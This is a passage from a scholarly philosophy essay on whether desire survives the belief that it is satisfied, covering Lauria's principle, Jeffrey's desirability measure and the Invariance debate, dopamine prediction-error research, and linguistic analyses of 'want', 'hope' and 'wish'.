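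The principle would also make Heathwood's theory of pleasure impossible while leaving his theory of pain intact. On his approach, a pain is a sensation that its subject wants *not* to be having. The principle allows this desire, since a person in pain does not believe that she is free of the pain. Yet Heathwood thinks it a merit of his approach that it explains why pleasure and pain are opposites.

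A possible replacement for the desire that Heathwood needs is a successor desire, a new desire for the sensation to continue. Richard Brandt roughly defined a pleasant experience as one that makes the person want it to continue. That fits the principle very well, since the continuation lies in the future. Heathwood thinks that an objection from David Perry defeats this definition. A man passing a garden may enjoy the scent of the flowers without sniffing, lingering or having any inclination to do either, and without caring whether the scent lasts. If Perry is right, wanting a sensation to continue cannot be what makes it pleasant, and anyone who wants to explain pleasure by desire must allow desires for what is happening now.

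Anyone who doubts that desire explains pleasure can reject this argument. According to *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, philosophers have tended to explain pleasure either by an attitude or by how the experience feels. Smuts (2011) defends the second kind of theory in *The feels good theory of pleasure*. He argues that the experiences we call pleasures all feel good, and that explaining pleasure by our reaction to it gets the explanation backwards. On his view, a person can enjoy a massage whether or not she wants anything, so Lauria's principle is compatible with her pleasure.

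The defender can also keep most of Heathwood's theory but replace "desiring" with "liking". Other philosophers have held that a sensation is pleasant if the subject likes it, and Heathwood says that liking something, unlike desiring it, entails believing that it is the case. He comes close to this rival view when he answers an objection. The philosopher Fred Feldman had imagined a researcher who makes himself dizzy so often for his work that he comes to want dizziness for its own sake, though it never feels pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the man really wants the feeling for its own sake, then he favours it, is attracted to it, likes it, and so finds it pleasant. Someone who accepts these steps may well conclude that the theory should have been stated in terms of liking.

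Heathwood anticipates this. By "desire" he means only favouring something, or giving it a mental thumbs up, and he says the quarrel about whether people can desire what they have is "more verbal than ontological". His view requires that people can have this attitude towards present things, and that some use of the word "desire" covers it. If Héloise's preference and Moe's wish to have won are examples, the attitude exists, and the pleasure argument establishes less about the word than about how much we would lose by refusing to have any word for the attitude.

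Lauria's principle also causes a problem for theories of what makes a life go well. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the simplest desire theory, on which a person benefits whenever something she wants comes about. Derek Parfit objected by imagining that he meets a stranger once and hopes the stranger will recover from a disease. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, the recovery hardly seems to make Parfit's life better. One solution is to count only desires that the person knows are satisfied. R. M. Hare defended another restriction, which is to count only desires about what is going on while one has them. If we adopt both, Parfit benefits only when he wants the stranger to be well and knows that the stranger is well. Under Lauria's principle, nobody is ever in that position, so nobody would ever benefit from anything. Oddie makes the related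 point that it would be strange for well-being to depend on satisfied desires if there were no such desires.

A defender could say that the benefit comes when the belief arrives and the desire gives way to contentment. But the man with the sugary cereal also gets what he wanted, knows it, and stops wanting it, and he is merely disappointed. On Oddie's account, he differs from a contented person because he has lost his preference while she has kept hers. The defender thinks both have lost the desire, so he has to explain the difference by what replaced it.

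### Readiness to protect

Philosophers who define desires as dispositions to act usually have in mind efforts to bring something about, but the same disposition can also lead someone to keep something in place. Romeo wants Juliet to fare well all his life. In Lauria and Deonna's description, the desire exists while he sleeps and shows itself every time she suffers. When she isn't suffering, he has nothing to do about it, and for much of that time he presumably believes that she is faring well. If the desire can exist through a night's sleep without showing itself, it can also exist through a month in which he believes she is faring well.

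María Alvarez thinks that a desire can show not only in action but also in what someone says, or in the pleasure with which she looks forward to something. Alvarez also thinks that desires differ from physical dispositions such as fragility. A glass may be fragile and never break, but a person who never thinks about holidays, never expects to enjoy one and never considers taking one does not want a holiday. If she is right, defenders of the survival view cannot assume that a person has a desire for everything she values, whether or not that desire ever shows. A man who has never thought about the oxygen in his bedroom may not want it to be there, even if he would struggle for air without it. Romeo's desire easily meets Alvarez's condition, as does that of the parent who asks how school was and listens for a cough.

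Pineda-Oliva accepts Lauria's principle and also defines desires as dispositions to act, so he faces the problem that wishes about the past raised for that definition. He says that someone can desire a drop in temperature she cannot bring about, provided that she *would* try to lower it if she came to believe she could. But a woman who is comfortably cool would also turn on the fan if she came to believe the room was warming up, so it is hard to see why she has no desire to be cool.

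### The reward system

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. To want juice, for example, is to have a brain that counts getting juice as a reward and adjusts itself accordingly. Schroeder thinks that action and pleasure are among the usual effects of desire rather than part of what desire is, and that a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel. Many people will find that hard to accept, but he defends it on empirical grounds, arguing that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the things people associate with desire.

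How this system responds to an expected reward is therefore relevant to whether desires last. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when a drop of fruit juice arrived without warning. After the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and stopped responding to the juice itself. If the signal came but the juice did not, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice was due. The standard interpretation is that they register a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. A fully expected reward produces no error and therefore no response.

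The drop in firing when the juice fails to come makes it unlikely that the monkeys had stopped wanting it, as the response to the juice alone might suggest. The brain would register a missing drop of juice as a loss only if it still treated juice as a reward. So the recordings suggest both a lasting state, in which the brain treats juice as a reward, and a signal that changes with what the animal expects. If desire is the lasting state, as Schroeder holds, then it survives full prediction.

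The recordings are less informative about belief. A monkey that expects juice is like Lauria's traveller who believes that she *will* go to Los Angeles, and his principle does not apply to her. A neuron's adjusted response is also not a belief that the juice has come. Moreover, the monkey gets a different drop of juice on each trial. Its brain continues to treat juice as a reward, which shows that it will want the next drop. Lauria can accept that, and the recordings do not show whether the monkey still wants the drop it has just swallowed. Pineda-Oliva considers a similar case in which a standing desire for chocolate lasts for years, while each desire for a particular piece ends when the person eats it.

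Philosophers who begin from the reward system can reach different answers, depending on which part of its working they identify with desire. Carolyn Morillo argued that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Her view seems to imply that the monkeys have no desire when the expected juice arrives, since there is no burst of dopamine. Schroeder would say that they want juice throughout.

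Later research counts against Morillo's side of this disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) indicating that rats without their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and a later review of drugs that cause pleasure independently of the system. Berridge came to distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and Heathwood quotes him as holding that "wanting" can be active without "liking", which may help to explain addiction. So the dopamine signal probably isn't the gladness people feel when they get what they want. This removes one reason to think that a desire ends when the signal does, but it doesn't directly support the idea that a person can want what she believes she has, because someone can accept every experiment and still reject Schroeder's definition.

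### How much of the dispute is verbal

Defenders of Lauria's principle can agree that *something* lasts in Héloise, the parent and Romeo. They call it valuing, preference or contentment, or they say that a new desire to keep *p* has replaced the original one. If they and their opponents expected the same behaviour in every situation, they would disagree only about the word "desire". Three situations look like promising tests of whether their expectations differ.

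Suppose first that the parent hears of a measles outbreak at her daughter's school and calls the doctor. Oddie can predict the call by saying that a preference she had all along now leads her to act. A defender can predict it too, by saying that she wanted her daughter to *stay* well, which the outbreak threatens.

They also agree about what happens when someone loses the belief, but the defender can't always explain it by a successor desire. When Moe learns that he didn't win, he is crushed at once. A wish to go on having won would not explain this, any more than it would with the gambler's coin toss. The defender must explain it by Moe's having valued the victory, since his contentment ended with the belief.

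An offer to trade *p* away looks more promising, since a price measures how much someone cares. Suppose Cheapskate's friend offers him five pounds to move his car into the garage, and he refuses because he would rather have it washed. On Oddie's view, his price depends on how much better it seems to him to have the car outside than inside, and learning where the car is need not change that. Someone who thinks the desire ends once he believes the car is outside could reply that the price measures only a new desire for it to stay there. This reply is always available, because a real trade takes effect only after someone accepts it and so concerns the future. If the new desire rests on the same valuation as the old one, it should also have the same price.

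The views differ over which lasting state explains such behaviour. Lauria and Deonna mention Lauria's example of a clinically depressed Othello, who still thinks it good that Desdemona should be well but, because of his depression, does not desire it. If this is possible, valuing something is not enough to make anyone act for it. Two parents might both know that their daughters are healthy and think this good, yet one, like the depressed Othello, would do nothing if her daughter fell ill, while the other would rush to help. They differ now, while both girls are well, and the difference cannot be in what they value. Someone who denies that the second parent has a desire now may say that she is disposed to form one as soon as she has doubts. But this disposition lasts as long as her belief does, has the same object, varies in strength and makes her act when the girl is in danger. Anyone who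 defines desires as dispositions to act will find it hard to say why this disposition isn't a desire.

A defender who defines desire in some other way can still hold that it survives. She might describe a man who likes his garden gate shut but has long forgotten why. He sees that it is shut and stops thinking about it. Later he notices it open and gets up to close it. If he had to work out again why a shut gate would be good, he would probably stay in his chair, and it would make sense to say that his desire had ended. But if he closes the gate without a thought, whatever moved him to do so was already there while the gate was shut.

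## How strongly one desires what one has learned: the decision-theoretic accounts

A man may want his gate shut very much or only slightly. Decision theorists represent the strength of his desire by a number, so they can ask what happens to that number once he sees that the gate is shut. The philosopher David Lewis assumed that it stays the same. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016) that this assumption conflicts with the theory Lewis was using, from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Jeffrey's theory, as they present it, the number falls to zero.

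### Desirability as an average

Suppose Sam has one of the four tickets in a raffle. The prize is a sealed hamper, which is equally likely to hold a ham, worth £12 to him, or some jam, worth £4. Losing is worth nothing to him. Let *A* be the proposition that Sam wins. Jeffrey calculates how good *A* is by averaging the values of the ways *A* could be true, weighting each by how probable it is if *A* is true. For Sam that is (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 4) = 8.

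More generally, take any list of possibilities *S₁*, *S₂* and so on, exactly one of which is true. The *desirability* of *A*, written V(*A*), is then

V(*A*) = P(*S₁* | *A*) × V(*A* and *S₁*) + P(*S₂* | *A*) × V(*A* and *S₂*) + …

Sam's chance of winning does not appear in this sum, because every weight is a probability *given* that he wins. That chance matters only for deciding where the scale's zero should be.

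Jeffrey took V(*A*) to measure how welcome the news that *A* would be. A tautology, such as "Sam wins or he doesn't", is no news to anyone, so he gave it a desirability of zero. This is the *neutral point*. Good news lies above it and bad news below. If *T* is the tautology, and the two possibilities are *A* and not-*A*, the averaging formula becomes

V(*T*) = V(*A*)P(*A*) + V(not-*A*)P(not-*A*) = 0.

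The figures of 8 for winning and 0 for losing don't satisfy this equation, because with a one-in-four chance of winning, their average is 2. Subtracting 2 from both makes the average zero, so V(*A*) = 6 and V(not-*A*) = −2.

Now the organiser reads out the winning number. Sam thinks it was his, and his credence that he has won rises to 0.9. The average of 8 and 0, weighted by this credence, is 7.2, and subtracting that leaves V(*A*) = 0.8 and V(not-*A*) = −7.2. Finally he sees his number on the board and becomes certain, so the average is 8 and V(*A*) = 0.

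| Sam's credence that he has won | V(*A*) | V(not-*A*) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −7.2 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The same thing happens with any proposition. As P(*A*) approaches 1, P(not-*A*) approaches 0. Unless V(not-*A*) grows without limit, the second term of the equation also approaches 0, and V(*A*) approaches V(*T*). Jeffrey concluded that someone who believes a proposition is true "cannot desire that it be true". Bradley and Stefánsson quote this sentence and take Socrates to make much the same claim in the *Symposium*.

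They think the result fits the way people respond to news. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be excited to learn that she will, but she would be devastated to learn that she won't. Likewise, in the table, as Sam grows more confident, the news that he has won becomes less welcome and the news that he has lost becomes much worse.

In the table, Sam's V(*A*) is always 8 × (1 − P(*A*)), the value of winning rather than losing multiplied by his remaining doubt. Lauria's "sufficient degree of credence" left vague how desire changes as credence rises. On Jeffrey's account, desire shrinks in exact proportion to the doubt, with no sudden drop at any point.

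Jeffrey's conclusion is therefore strictly true only of people who are certain. The mother whose credence in her daughter's health rose to 0.98 after the blood test by any ordinary standard believes that the girl is healthy. If the girl's health is worth 1,000 to her on Sam's scale, its desirability is still 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, more than three times the desirability of winning for Sam when he expected to lose. So by Jeffrey's measure, a desire that someone believes satisfied can be stronger than another that she believes unsatisfied.

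### The gap between winning and losing

While V(*A*) fell from 6 to 0.8, the difference between V(*A*) and V(not-*A*) stayed at 8. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) explains this by assuming that when only someone's credences in *A* and not-*A* change, she has no reason to change how much better she considers one than the other. The simplest rule that fits this assumption is to subtract the same amount from both desirabilities. That amount is the average of the old desirabilities, weighted by the new credences. When Sam's credence in *A* rises to 0.9, it is (6 × 0.9) + (−2 × 0.1) = 5.2, so V(*A*) becomes 0.8 and V(not-*A*) becomes −7.2. Bradley describes this amount as how much better the world has turned out to be than the agent expected.

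The gap stays the same only if Sam's view of what winning would involve does too. If he learns that the hamper holds the ham, winning becomes worth 12 more than losing. So a belief can affect desirability in two ways. Learning what is in the hamper changes how much better Sam thinks it is to win than to lose, while hearing his number read out changes only how strongly he expects to win.

Bradley also proves that such changes are reversible as long as every probability involved stays above zero. Suppose that Sam, while his credence is still 0.9, discovers that the organiser was only testing the microphone with a made-up number and has yet to draw a ticket. His credence goes back to 0.25, and the desirability of winning returns to exactly 6, because it depends on the gap and the credence, and only the credence changed. Jeffrey's theory therefore explains well how a desire can come back with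 the same object and the same strength when someone gives up a belief, which was awkward for the death of desire principle to explain.

The explanation fails when Sam is completely certain. V(not-*A*) is then multiplied by zero in the equation, so any finite value would satisfy it. We also cannot calculate the value by averaging over the different ways of losing, because that requires their probabilities given that he lost, and the usual definition of those probabilities divides by P(not-*A*), which is now zero. The formula does not imply that the empty space in the table should be −8, though that would be a natural choice because V(not-*A*) approaches −8 as his credence rises.

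To keep a value for losing, we have to add a value for each particular way of losing, which Sam retains even after ruling them all out, and a set of weights for combining these values. Sam might have lost to Mary, who would have shared the hamper with him, or to a stranger, who wouldn't have. Even when he is certain that he won, he can still have a view about which was more likely if he had lost. Some theories of probability allow for such views by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Anyone who thinks that the gap remains once the agent is certain needs something of this sort.

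A puzzle that Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker put to Jeffrey makes the gap look important. Suppose Sam has decided to collect his hamper and is certain that he will. The desirability of collecting it is then zero, the same as that of a tautology, so he seems to have no reason left to collect it. Jeffrey replied that Sam's indifference depends on his *actually* collecting it, and so can hardly stop him. Bradley adds that decisions seldom make people fully certain of what they will do. As long as Sam has any doubt, collecting the hamper remains better than leaving it by the same amount as before, so his growing confidence does not weaken his reason to act.

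Both replies seem right, but they make it harder to accept that V(*A*) measures the desire that moves Sam. As he walks towards the counter, V(*A*) is close to zero and falling. If he wants the hamper enough to keep walking, the strength of that desire is better represented by how much he prefers collecting the hamper to leaving it.

### Lewis's reason for thinking that nothing changes

The assumption that Lewis made is now called *Invariance*. Write V_A for an agent's desirabilities after she has learned *A*. Invariance is the claim that, for any rational agent and any *A*,

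V_A(*A*) = V(*A*).

Lewis assumed that learning *A* does not change how much an agent values *A*, and he used this assumption to argue against the view that rational agents desire things exactly as much as they believe them to be good. He defended the assumption by considering *maximally specific* cases, which leave nothing relevant undecided. He thought that if learning *A* leaves the value of each such case unchanged, it also leaves the value of *A* unchanged.

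Lewis thought a change in belief would leave the values of his cases unchanged because they specify what is good as well as the ordinary facts. He conceded that if a case specified only the ordinary facts, someone who changed her beliefs might also change her mind about how good it would be. As an example of his own cases, he asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He thought he had to call this good, since pain *is* good in the imagined case. His actual opinion of pain made him think the case wildly improbable, but did not affect the value he gave it.

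Bradley and Stefánsson object that this argument requires cases that settle everything about goodness, including whether those very cases are good. They see no reason for Lewis's opponents to believe in such cases. Someone can accept that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having any view on whether it would be good if that were good. In a framework developed by Bradley and Christian List, each possibility combines a complete set of ordinary facts with a complete set of facts about how good those ordinary facts are, but does not specify how good the combination is. People can still have beliefs about what is good in this framework, and Invariance need not hold.

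This answers Lewis's argument, but Invariance might still be true for another reason. Stefánsson makes the direct case against it in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), arguing that it is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory and fails on the most common interpretations of desirability. Once Sam knows that he has won, "Sam has won" is no more news to him than a tautology is, so its desirability is zero. Before he knew, it was 6. If Invariance were true, these two values would have to be equal, and by the same reasoning every proposition a person could learn would have a desirability of zero, which is absurd.

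The argument also works if we measure desirability by what someone would give up to get a thing, as economists often do, instead of by news. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that this amount also changes when she learns that she has the thing. Sam, with one chance in four, would pay up to £6 to turn his chance into a certain win. With a credence of 0.9 he would pay up to 80p, and once he knows that he has won he would pay nothing. These amounts match the values of V(*A*) in the table.

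We could also ask a second price, which is how much someone would have to pay Sam to accept losing for certain. At the start, £2 would be enough, because that is what his chance is worth. When he is nearly sure that he has won, he would want £7.20, and when he knows it, he would want £8. The two prices always add up to £8. So when someone learns that they have what they wanted, their desire disappears if we measure it by what they would give up to get it, but is at its strongest if we measure it by what they would accept to lose it. The mother would pay nothing today to make her healthy daughter healthy, but presumably no sum would persuade her to let her daughter fall ill.

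Bradley and Stefánsson consider a philosopher who believes that goodness is objective and so cannot accept that a proposition becomes less good as it becomes more probable. They reply that the ranking of possible worlds from best to worst need not change. Only the desirability numbers change, because Jeffrey measures them relative to the tautology. Bradley and Stefánsson do not claim that learning *A* makes anyone value *A* less in comparison with other things.

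### Two scales for the same preferences

This reply nearly concedes the point Schwarz makes against Stefánsson in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Schwarz derives Invariance from Jeffrey's averaging formula. Suppose that each possible world, or complete way things could be, has a value that learning does not alter. The desirability of *A* is the average of the values of the worlds in which *A* is true, weighted by their probabilities given *A*. When Sam learns that he has won, the ham and the jam remain equally likely, so winning is still worth (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 4) = 8. Learning any proposition *A* leaves the probabilities given *A* unchanged, so it also leaves the desirability of *A* unchanged, and Invariance follows.

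The same theory therefore seems both to imply and to contradict Invariance. Schwarz attributes this to the two derivations holding different things fixed. Stefánsson's keeps the value of the tautology at zero, while Schwarz's keeps the values of the worlds unchanged. Both can be held fixed only if *A* was neutral to begin with.

Schwarz illustrates this with two equally probable worlds, worth +1 and −1, so that the tautology is worth 0. The agent then learns that the second world is the actual one. If the values of worlds stay fixed, that world is still worth −1 (his post has +1 here, which must be a slip), and so is the tautology, because there is now only one way for it to be true. If the tautology stays at 0, that world's value has to rise to 0, so the actual world is no longer bad on this scale, even though the agent has had bad news.

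Schwarz compares the choice between these to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and calls it "wrongheaded" to argue over which is correct. He credits the point to Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), which he thinks people have stopped reading. That would help explain why, as Stefánsson observes, Jeffrey himself accepted a claim that implies Invariance.

Measuring height on a mountain is a better comparison than Celsius and Fahrenheit, which both have fixed zeros. A climber can measure the summit's height from sea level or from her own boots. Its height above sea level never changes, but its height above her boots shrinks to zero as she climbs to the top, while the beach gets further below her. The summit is the same distance above the beach on either measure. Jeffrey's neutral point moves with the climber, whereas Sam's original figures of 8 for winning and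 0 for losing are measured from a fixed zero, like sea level.

### The desirability of one thing given another

The same choice arises when we ask how desirable *A* is on the supposition that *B* is true. The answer is V(*A* and *B*) if the values of worlds stay fixed, and V(*A* and *B*) − V(*B*) if the tautology's value stays at zero. *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Bradley 2022) calls these the *absolute* and *relative* measures. The first represents how good things would be if both *A* and *B* were true, and the second represents how much *A* would add if *B* were already true.

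Invariance is the special case in which *A* and *B* are the same proposition. The absolute desirability of winning given that one has won is still V(*A*), but the relative desirability is V(*A*) − V(*A*), which is zero.

Schwarz retells Bradley's 1999 argument for the relative measure. Suppose that *A* and *B* are each worth $5 to you, and that neither affects the value or probability of the other, so that together they are worth $10. It seems clear that, on the supposition that *B* is already true, you should pay $5 for *A*. By the absolute measure, you should pay $10.

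In the 2007 paper Bradley argues that anyone who treated other figures as prices could be made to lose money. For example, with the same numbers, someone sells you *B* for $5. You now suppose that *B* is true and, following the absolute measure, pay $10 for *A*. You have spent $15 on a pair that you value at $10, and if the seller buys it back for $10, you have lost $5. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, since nobody can sell the truth of a proposition, and an extra dollar is not always worth the same to someone.

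A more serious limitation is that the argument assumes we want a price. Schwarz grants that the relative measure is the natural one for that purpose, but he thinks other tests favour the absolute measure. Suppose we measure how desirable something is by how happy a person would be on learning it. If she already has *B* and learns *A*, she has both, and her happiness plausibly depends on both. This test seems to favour the absolute measure if we mean how happy she is after hearing the news, but it favours the relative measure if we mean how much *happier* the news makes her.

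Bradley has another argument, which does not involve money. He thinks we should be able to say when the desirability of one thing is independent of another, and that if *A* is independent of *B*, *B* should be independent of *A*. The relative measure allows this, because two things are independent on it when having both is worth the sum of their separate values. On the absolute measure, *A* would count as independent of *B* whenever having both was worth the same as having *A* alone. Suppose Sam doesn't care whether his hamper comes with a ribbon. The hamper with a ribbon is worth the same as the hamper, so the hamper is independent of the ribbon. But the hamper with a ribbon is worth much more than a ribbon, so the ribbon is not independent of the hamper. Every proposition would also be independent of itself. This is a good reason not to define independence with the absolute measure, though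 someone could use that measure for other purposes.

James Joyce, a decision theorist, has another use for the absolute measure. In an example that Bradley discusses, someone is choosing between birdwatching and surfing without knowing whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks she has to compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars if she goes birdwatching with how good it would be if she goes surfing. Relative measures are unsuitable for this because their zero point changes with the supposition. Bradley replies that she can simply compare whole outcomes, such as birdwatching with binoculars and surfing with binoculars, from her present point of view. But the value of birdwatching with binoculars is the value the absolute measure gives to binoculars given birdwatching, so Joyce and Bradley are using the same number under different descriptions.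 Bradley agrees that both measures are of interest.

### Which number is the desire?

If the two scales represent the same preferences, Schwarz's warning against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of a scale applies to both sides. Jeffrey's zero does not by itself show that Sam has stopped wanting to win, nor does Invariance show that he still wants to. On the fixed scale, winning is worth 8 both before and after he learns that he has won, but the value of the tautology rises from 2 to 8. On either scale, he ends up valuing his win and the tautology equally.

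Distances between values are the same on both scales, whichever zero we choose. The distance between winning and the tautology, whose value is the average of everything Sam thinks might happen, measures how much better a win would be than what he already expects. It falls from 6 to 0.8 to 0 as he becomes more confident and then certain of winning. The distance between winning and losing stays at 8, even when he is certain, if we add what is needed to give losing a value in that case. Rescaling therefore cannot settle which distance is the strength of his desire, so it leaves open whether the desire survives.

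Measuring desire by the distance from what one expects has some odd consequences. Two students might care equally about passing an exam, so that for each of them passing would be 8 units better than failing. The weaker student gives herself a 25 per cent chance of passing, and the stronger gives herself 90 per cent. By this measure, the weaker student wants to pass seven and a half times as much as the stronger. That difference seems to be in how relieved each would be, and most people would say that they want to pass equally.

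It also assigns two strengths to what may be a single attitude. If Massin is right about desire and aversion, Sam's desire to win and his aversion to losing should be equally strong. But when his credence that he will win is 0.9, winning is only 0.8 above what he expects, while losing is 7.2 below it. The gap between winning and losing, by contrast, is the same for both attitudes.

The gap also explains the other figure, which is how much more a sure win is worth than what Sam already expects. It falls from £6 to zero as he becomes certain of winning, because he lacks three quarters of the probability at the start and none at the end. An extra tenth of a chance is worth 80p to him throughout, whether it takes him from 0.25 to 0.35 or from 0.9 to certainty. Once certain, he would still pay 80p to stop his chance from falling back to 0.9. So the figure combines how much Sam cares about winning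 with how much probability he has left to gain, and only the second falls to zero.

A defender of the death of desire principle can answer that desire is about what one has left to gain, and that the gap represents a preference, which nobody denied would last. This position is consistent, and Jeffrey's theory gives it an exact measure. But the measure does not depend on whether the thing desired has happened yet. A woman who is certain that she will be in Los Angeles next week has nothing left to gain from the news that she will, so by this measure she has already stopped wanting to go. Lauria thinks that she can still want to go, which is why he restricts his principle to what is or has been the case.

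## What people's reports of wanting show

Ordinary usage supports Lauria's view of this woman. It sounds fine to say that she wants to go to Los Angeles next week and is certain that she will, but wrong to say that she *hopes* to go and is certain that she will. Both sides appeal to judgements like these, so we need to know what must be true of a person for "want" to describe them correctly, and how much we can learn about a state of mind from facts about a verb.

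### Four verbs

Imagine a man whose brother is having an operation.

| Verb | What he must believe about *p* | When he would use it |
|---|---|---|
| hope | *p* may be true or false | "I hope it went well", before the surgeon comes out |
| wish | *p* is false, or out of reach | "I wish it had gone well", after bad news |
| be glad | *p* is true | "I'm glad it went well", after good news |
| want | disputed | "I want it to go well", beforehand |

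A person can hope that *p* even when *p* is about the past. Van Rooy's *Some analyses of pro-attitudes*, which compares several rules for interpreting desire reports, gives the example of hoping that someone survived an operation that is already over. He suggests that we can properly say someone hopes for *p* only if their beliefs rule out neither *p* nor not-*p*. He doesn't require this for "intend", since people can intend to do what they are sure they will do.

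"Wish" and "want" are closely connected grammatically. English speakers say "if Miranda knows the answer, Emily knows it" when they think Miranda may know, and "if Miranda knew the answer, Emily would know it" when they think she doesn't. Many languages use the same change of form to turn their word for "want" into a word for "wish". Von Fintel and Iatridou (2023), in *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking*, call this change *X-marking* and look for a single meaning behind its uses. If they are right to look for one, wanting and wishing may be the same attitude in people with different beliefs, much as Oddie thinks.

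But X-marking doesn't always signal that something is false. Someone who believes that Jones has taken arsenic can argue that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has. So the grammar alone doesn't establish that people can wish only for what they think is false. The grammar also connects wanting only with wishing, and the dispute is about whether gladness belongs with them.

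### Heim's rule for "want"

The most influential attempt to say what "want" requires comes from the linguist Irene Heim, in a 1992 paper on what sentences take for granted. If we hear that John wants to go to the films again, we assume that John believes he has been before. Heim therefore interpreted desire reports against the background of the subject's beliefs. As van Rooy presents her rule, we decide whether John wants to go to the films tonight as follows:

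1. Collect all the possible worlds that are consistent with what John believes. These are his *belief worlds*.
2. For each of them, find the most similar belief world in which he goes to the films, and the most similar one in which he doesn't.
3. See which of these two he prefers.
4. If he prefers the world with the film every time, he wants to go.

Suppose John doesn't know whether it will rain, but would rather be at the films than at home either way. He might still prefer a dry evening at home to a film in the rain. That doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't compare worlds that differ in the weather as well as in whether he sees a film.

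Suppose John becomes sure he will go to the films. He goes in all his belief worlds, so there are no worlds where he doesn't go to compare them with. The rule then gives no meaning to the claim that he wants to go. Van Rooy explicitly states that "want" normally presupposes that *p* is true in some but not all of the subject's belief worlds.

Heim noticed a sentence that breaks this condition. John has hired a babysitter because he wants to go to the films tonight. He is sure that he will go, yet it is natural to say that he wants to. To fix this, she sets aside John's belief that he will go before making the comparison. This is a *contraction* in the AGM sense. Giving up the belief makes more worlds possible, including some in which John stays at home, and the four steps then work as before.

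Contraction requires more information than the original rule did. Suppose a man is sure that he will be at the dentist's at nine, and dreads it. If we set this belief aside, he might not be there for many reasons, such as having a car crash on the way or cancelling. He prefers the dentist to a crash, so if we add only worlds in which he crashes, the rule implies that he wants to go. If we add the worlds in which he cancels, it may well imply that he doesn't. The definition of contraction requires us to remove the belief that he will be there, but to determine which other beliefs to remove with it, we also need to know which of his beliefs he would give up first.

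We also have to decide when to allow the repair. If we can always set aside the belief that *p*, then believing *p* never prevents anyone from wanting it, and Heim's rule can't explain why any such report sounds odd, including Sam's remark at Niagara. We might set aside only beliefs that depend on the person's own decisions. John is sure that he will go because he has decided to, so if we ignore his decision, his confidence goes too. But this restriction is too narrow for the way people talk. We can say that a football supporter wears her lucky scarf because she wants her team to win, even if she is sure that they will, and her confidence doesn't depend on any decision of hers.

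### Living where one wants to live

John's visit to the cinema is still to come, so Lauria's principle doesn't apply to it. The example instead counts against Jeffrey's view that certainty is enough to end a desire. A sentence would count against Lauria's principle only if it reported a desire for something the person believes is already the case.

People can say they want something they already have, as in Iatridou's example of someone who lives somewhere because she wants to live there. If a woman says that she lives in Lisbon because she wants to, she plainly believes she lives there. She says "want", not "wanted", and she is explaining her present situation.

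The obvious reply is that she wants to *go on* living there. This explains fairly well why she hasn't moved, and people who say where they live are usually thinking of years rather than moments. But it fits less well with her use of the present tense. Strictly, her present desire to go on living there can explain only where she will live from now on, and she would be living there today because of what she wanted yesterday. If that were what she meant, it would be more natural to say "because I wanted to."

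A woman who has just moved to Lisbon can say that she wants to live there, but not that she wants to move there, unless she means to do it again. The first report works only because living somewhere is an ongoing condition. Both reports can be about the same woman on the same day, so the difference is unlikely to come from how much she likes Lisbon. Part of it may be grammatical, since "to move" after "want" normally refers to a future event, while "to live" can refer to the present. If so, the oddness of saying that one wants to do what one has just done doesn't show that nobody can want what they believe is already the case.

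### Would a different rule help?

Other rules for "want" treat believed propositions differently. One simple rule, which van Rooy also sets out, is that John wants *p* if *p* is true in all the *best* of his belief worlds. This implies that if John wants something, he also wants whatever follows from it. The linguist Kai von Fintel accepted this consequence in 1999, while Heim rejected it. It seems to fail in some clear cases, such as when John hopes that his wife survived the accident but doesn't hope that she had an accident.

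Van Rooy, following Robert Stalnaker, answers that desires carry over only to propositions that distinguish between the possibilities still open. John already believes that the accident happened, so he can't hope for it. This may be right, but the example is a poor test, because John would also much rather there had been no accident. A better test is the case of a father who knows that his daughter won her race and hopes that she won by a wide margin. He is delighted that she won, yet it would be wrong to say that he hopes she won, and only his belief can explain why. This is good evidence about "hope", but the case of the supporter with the scarf suggests that "want" is less strict.

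Van Rooy also considers a rule based on Jeffrey's theory, on which John wants *p* if *p* is more desirable than a tautology. It handles a case that Heim's rule gets wrong. A German general must decide whether to attack France through Belgium or directly across the border. Either the French expect only a direct attack, or they are ready for both. If we add some illustrative values, the possibilities are:

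| | French expect only a direct attack | French are ready for both |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through Belgium | 10 | 4 |
| Attack directly | 0 | 5 |

When the French are ready for both attacks, the direct one is slightly better because it is easier to supply. Heim's rule compares worlds in which the French have made the same preparations, so it implies that the general doesn't want to go through Belgium. That seems wrong, since going through Belgium could bring an easy victory and is at worst slightly worse than attacking directly. If all four possibilities are equally likely, attacking through Belgium has a desirability of 7, compared with an average of 4.75 across all four, so the rule based on Jeffrey's theory implies that he wants to go through Belgium.

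But once the general has given the order and is certain that his army will go through Belgium, the difference disappears, as it did when Sam became certain of his raffle win. The rule then implies that the general no longer wants to go through Belgium, so it, like Heim's rule, has trouble with the example of John's babysitter.

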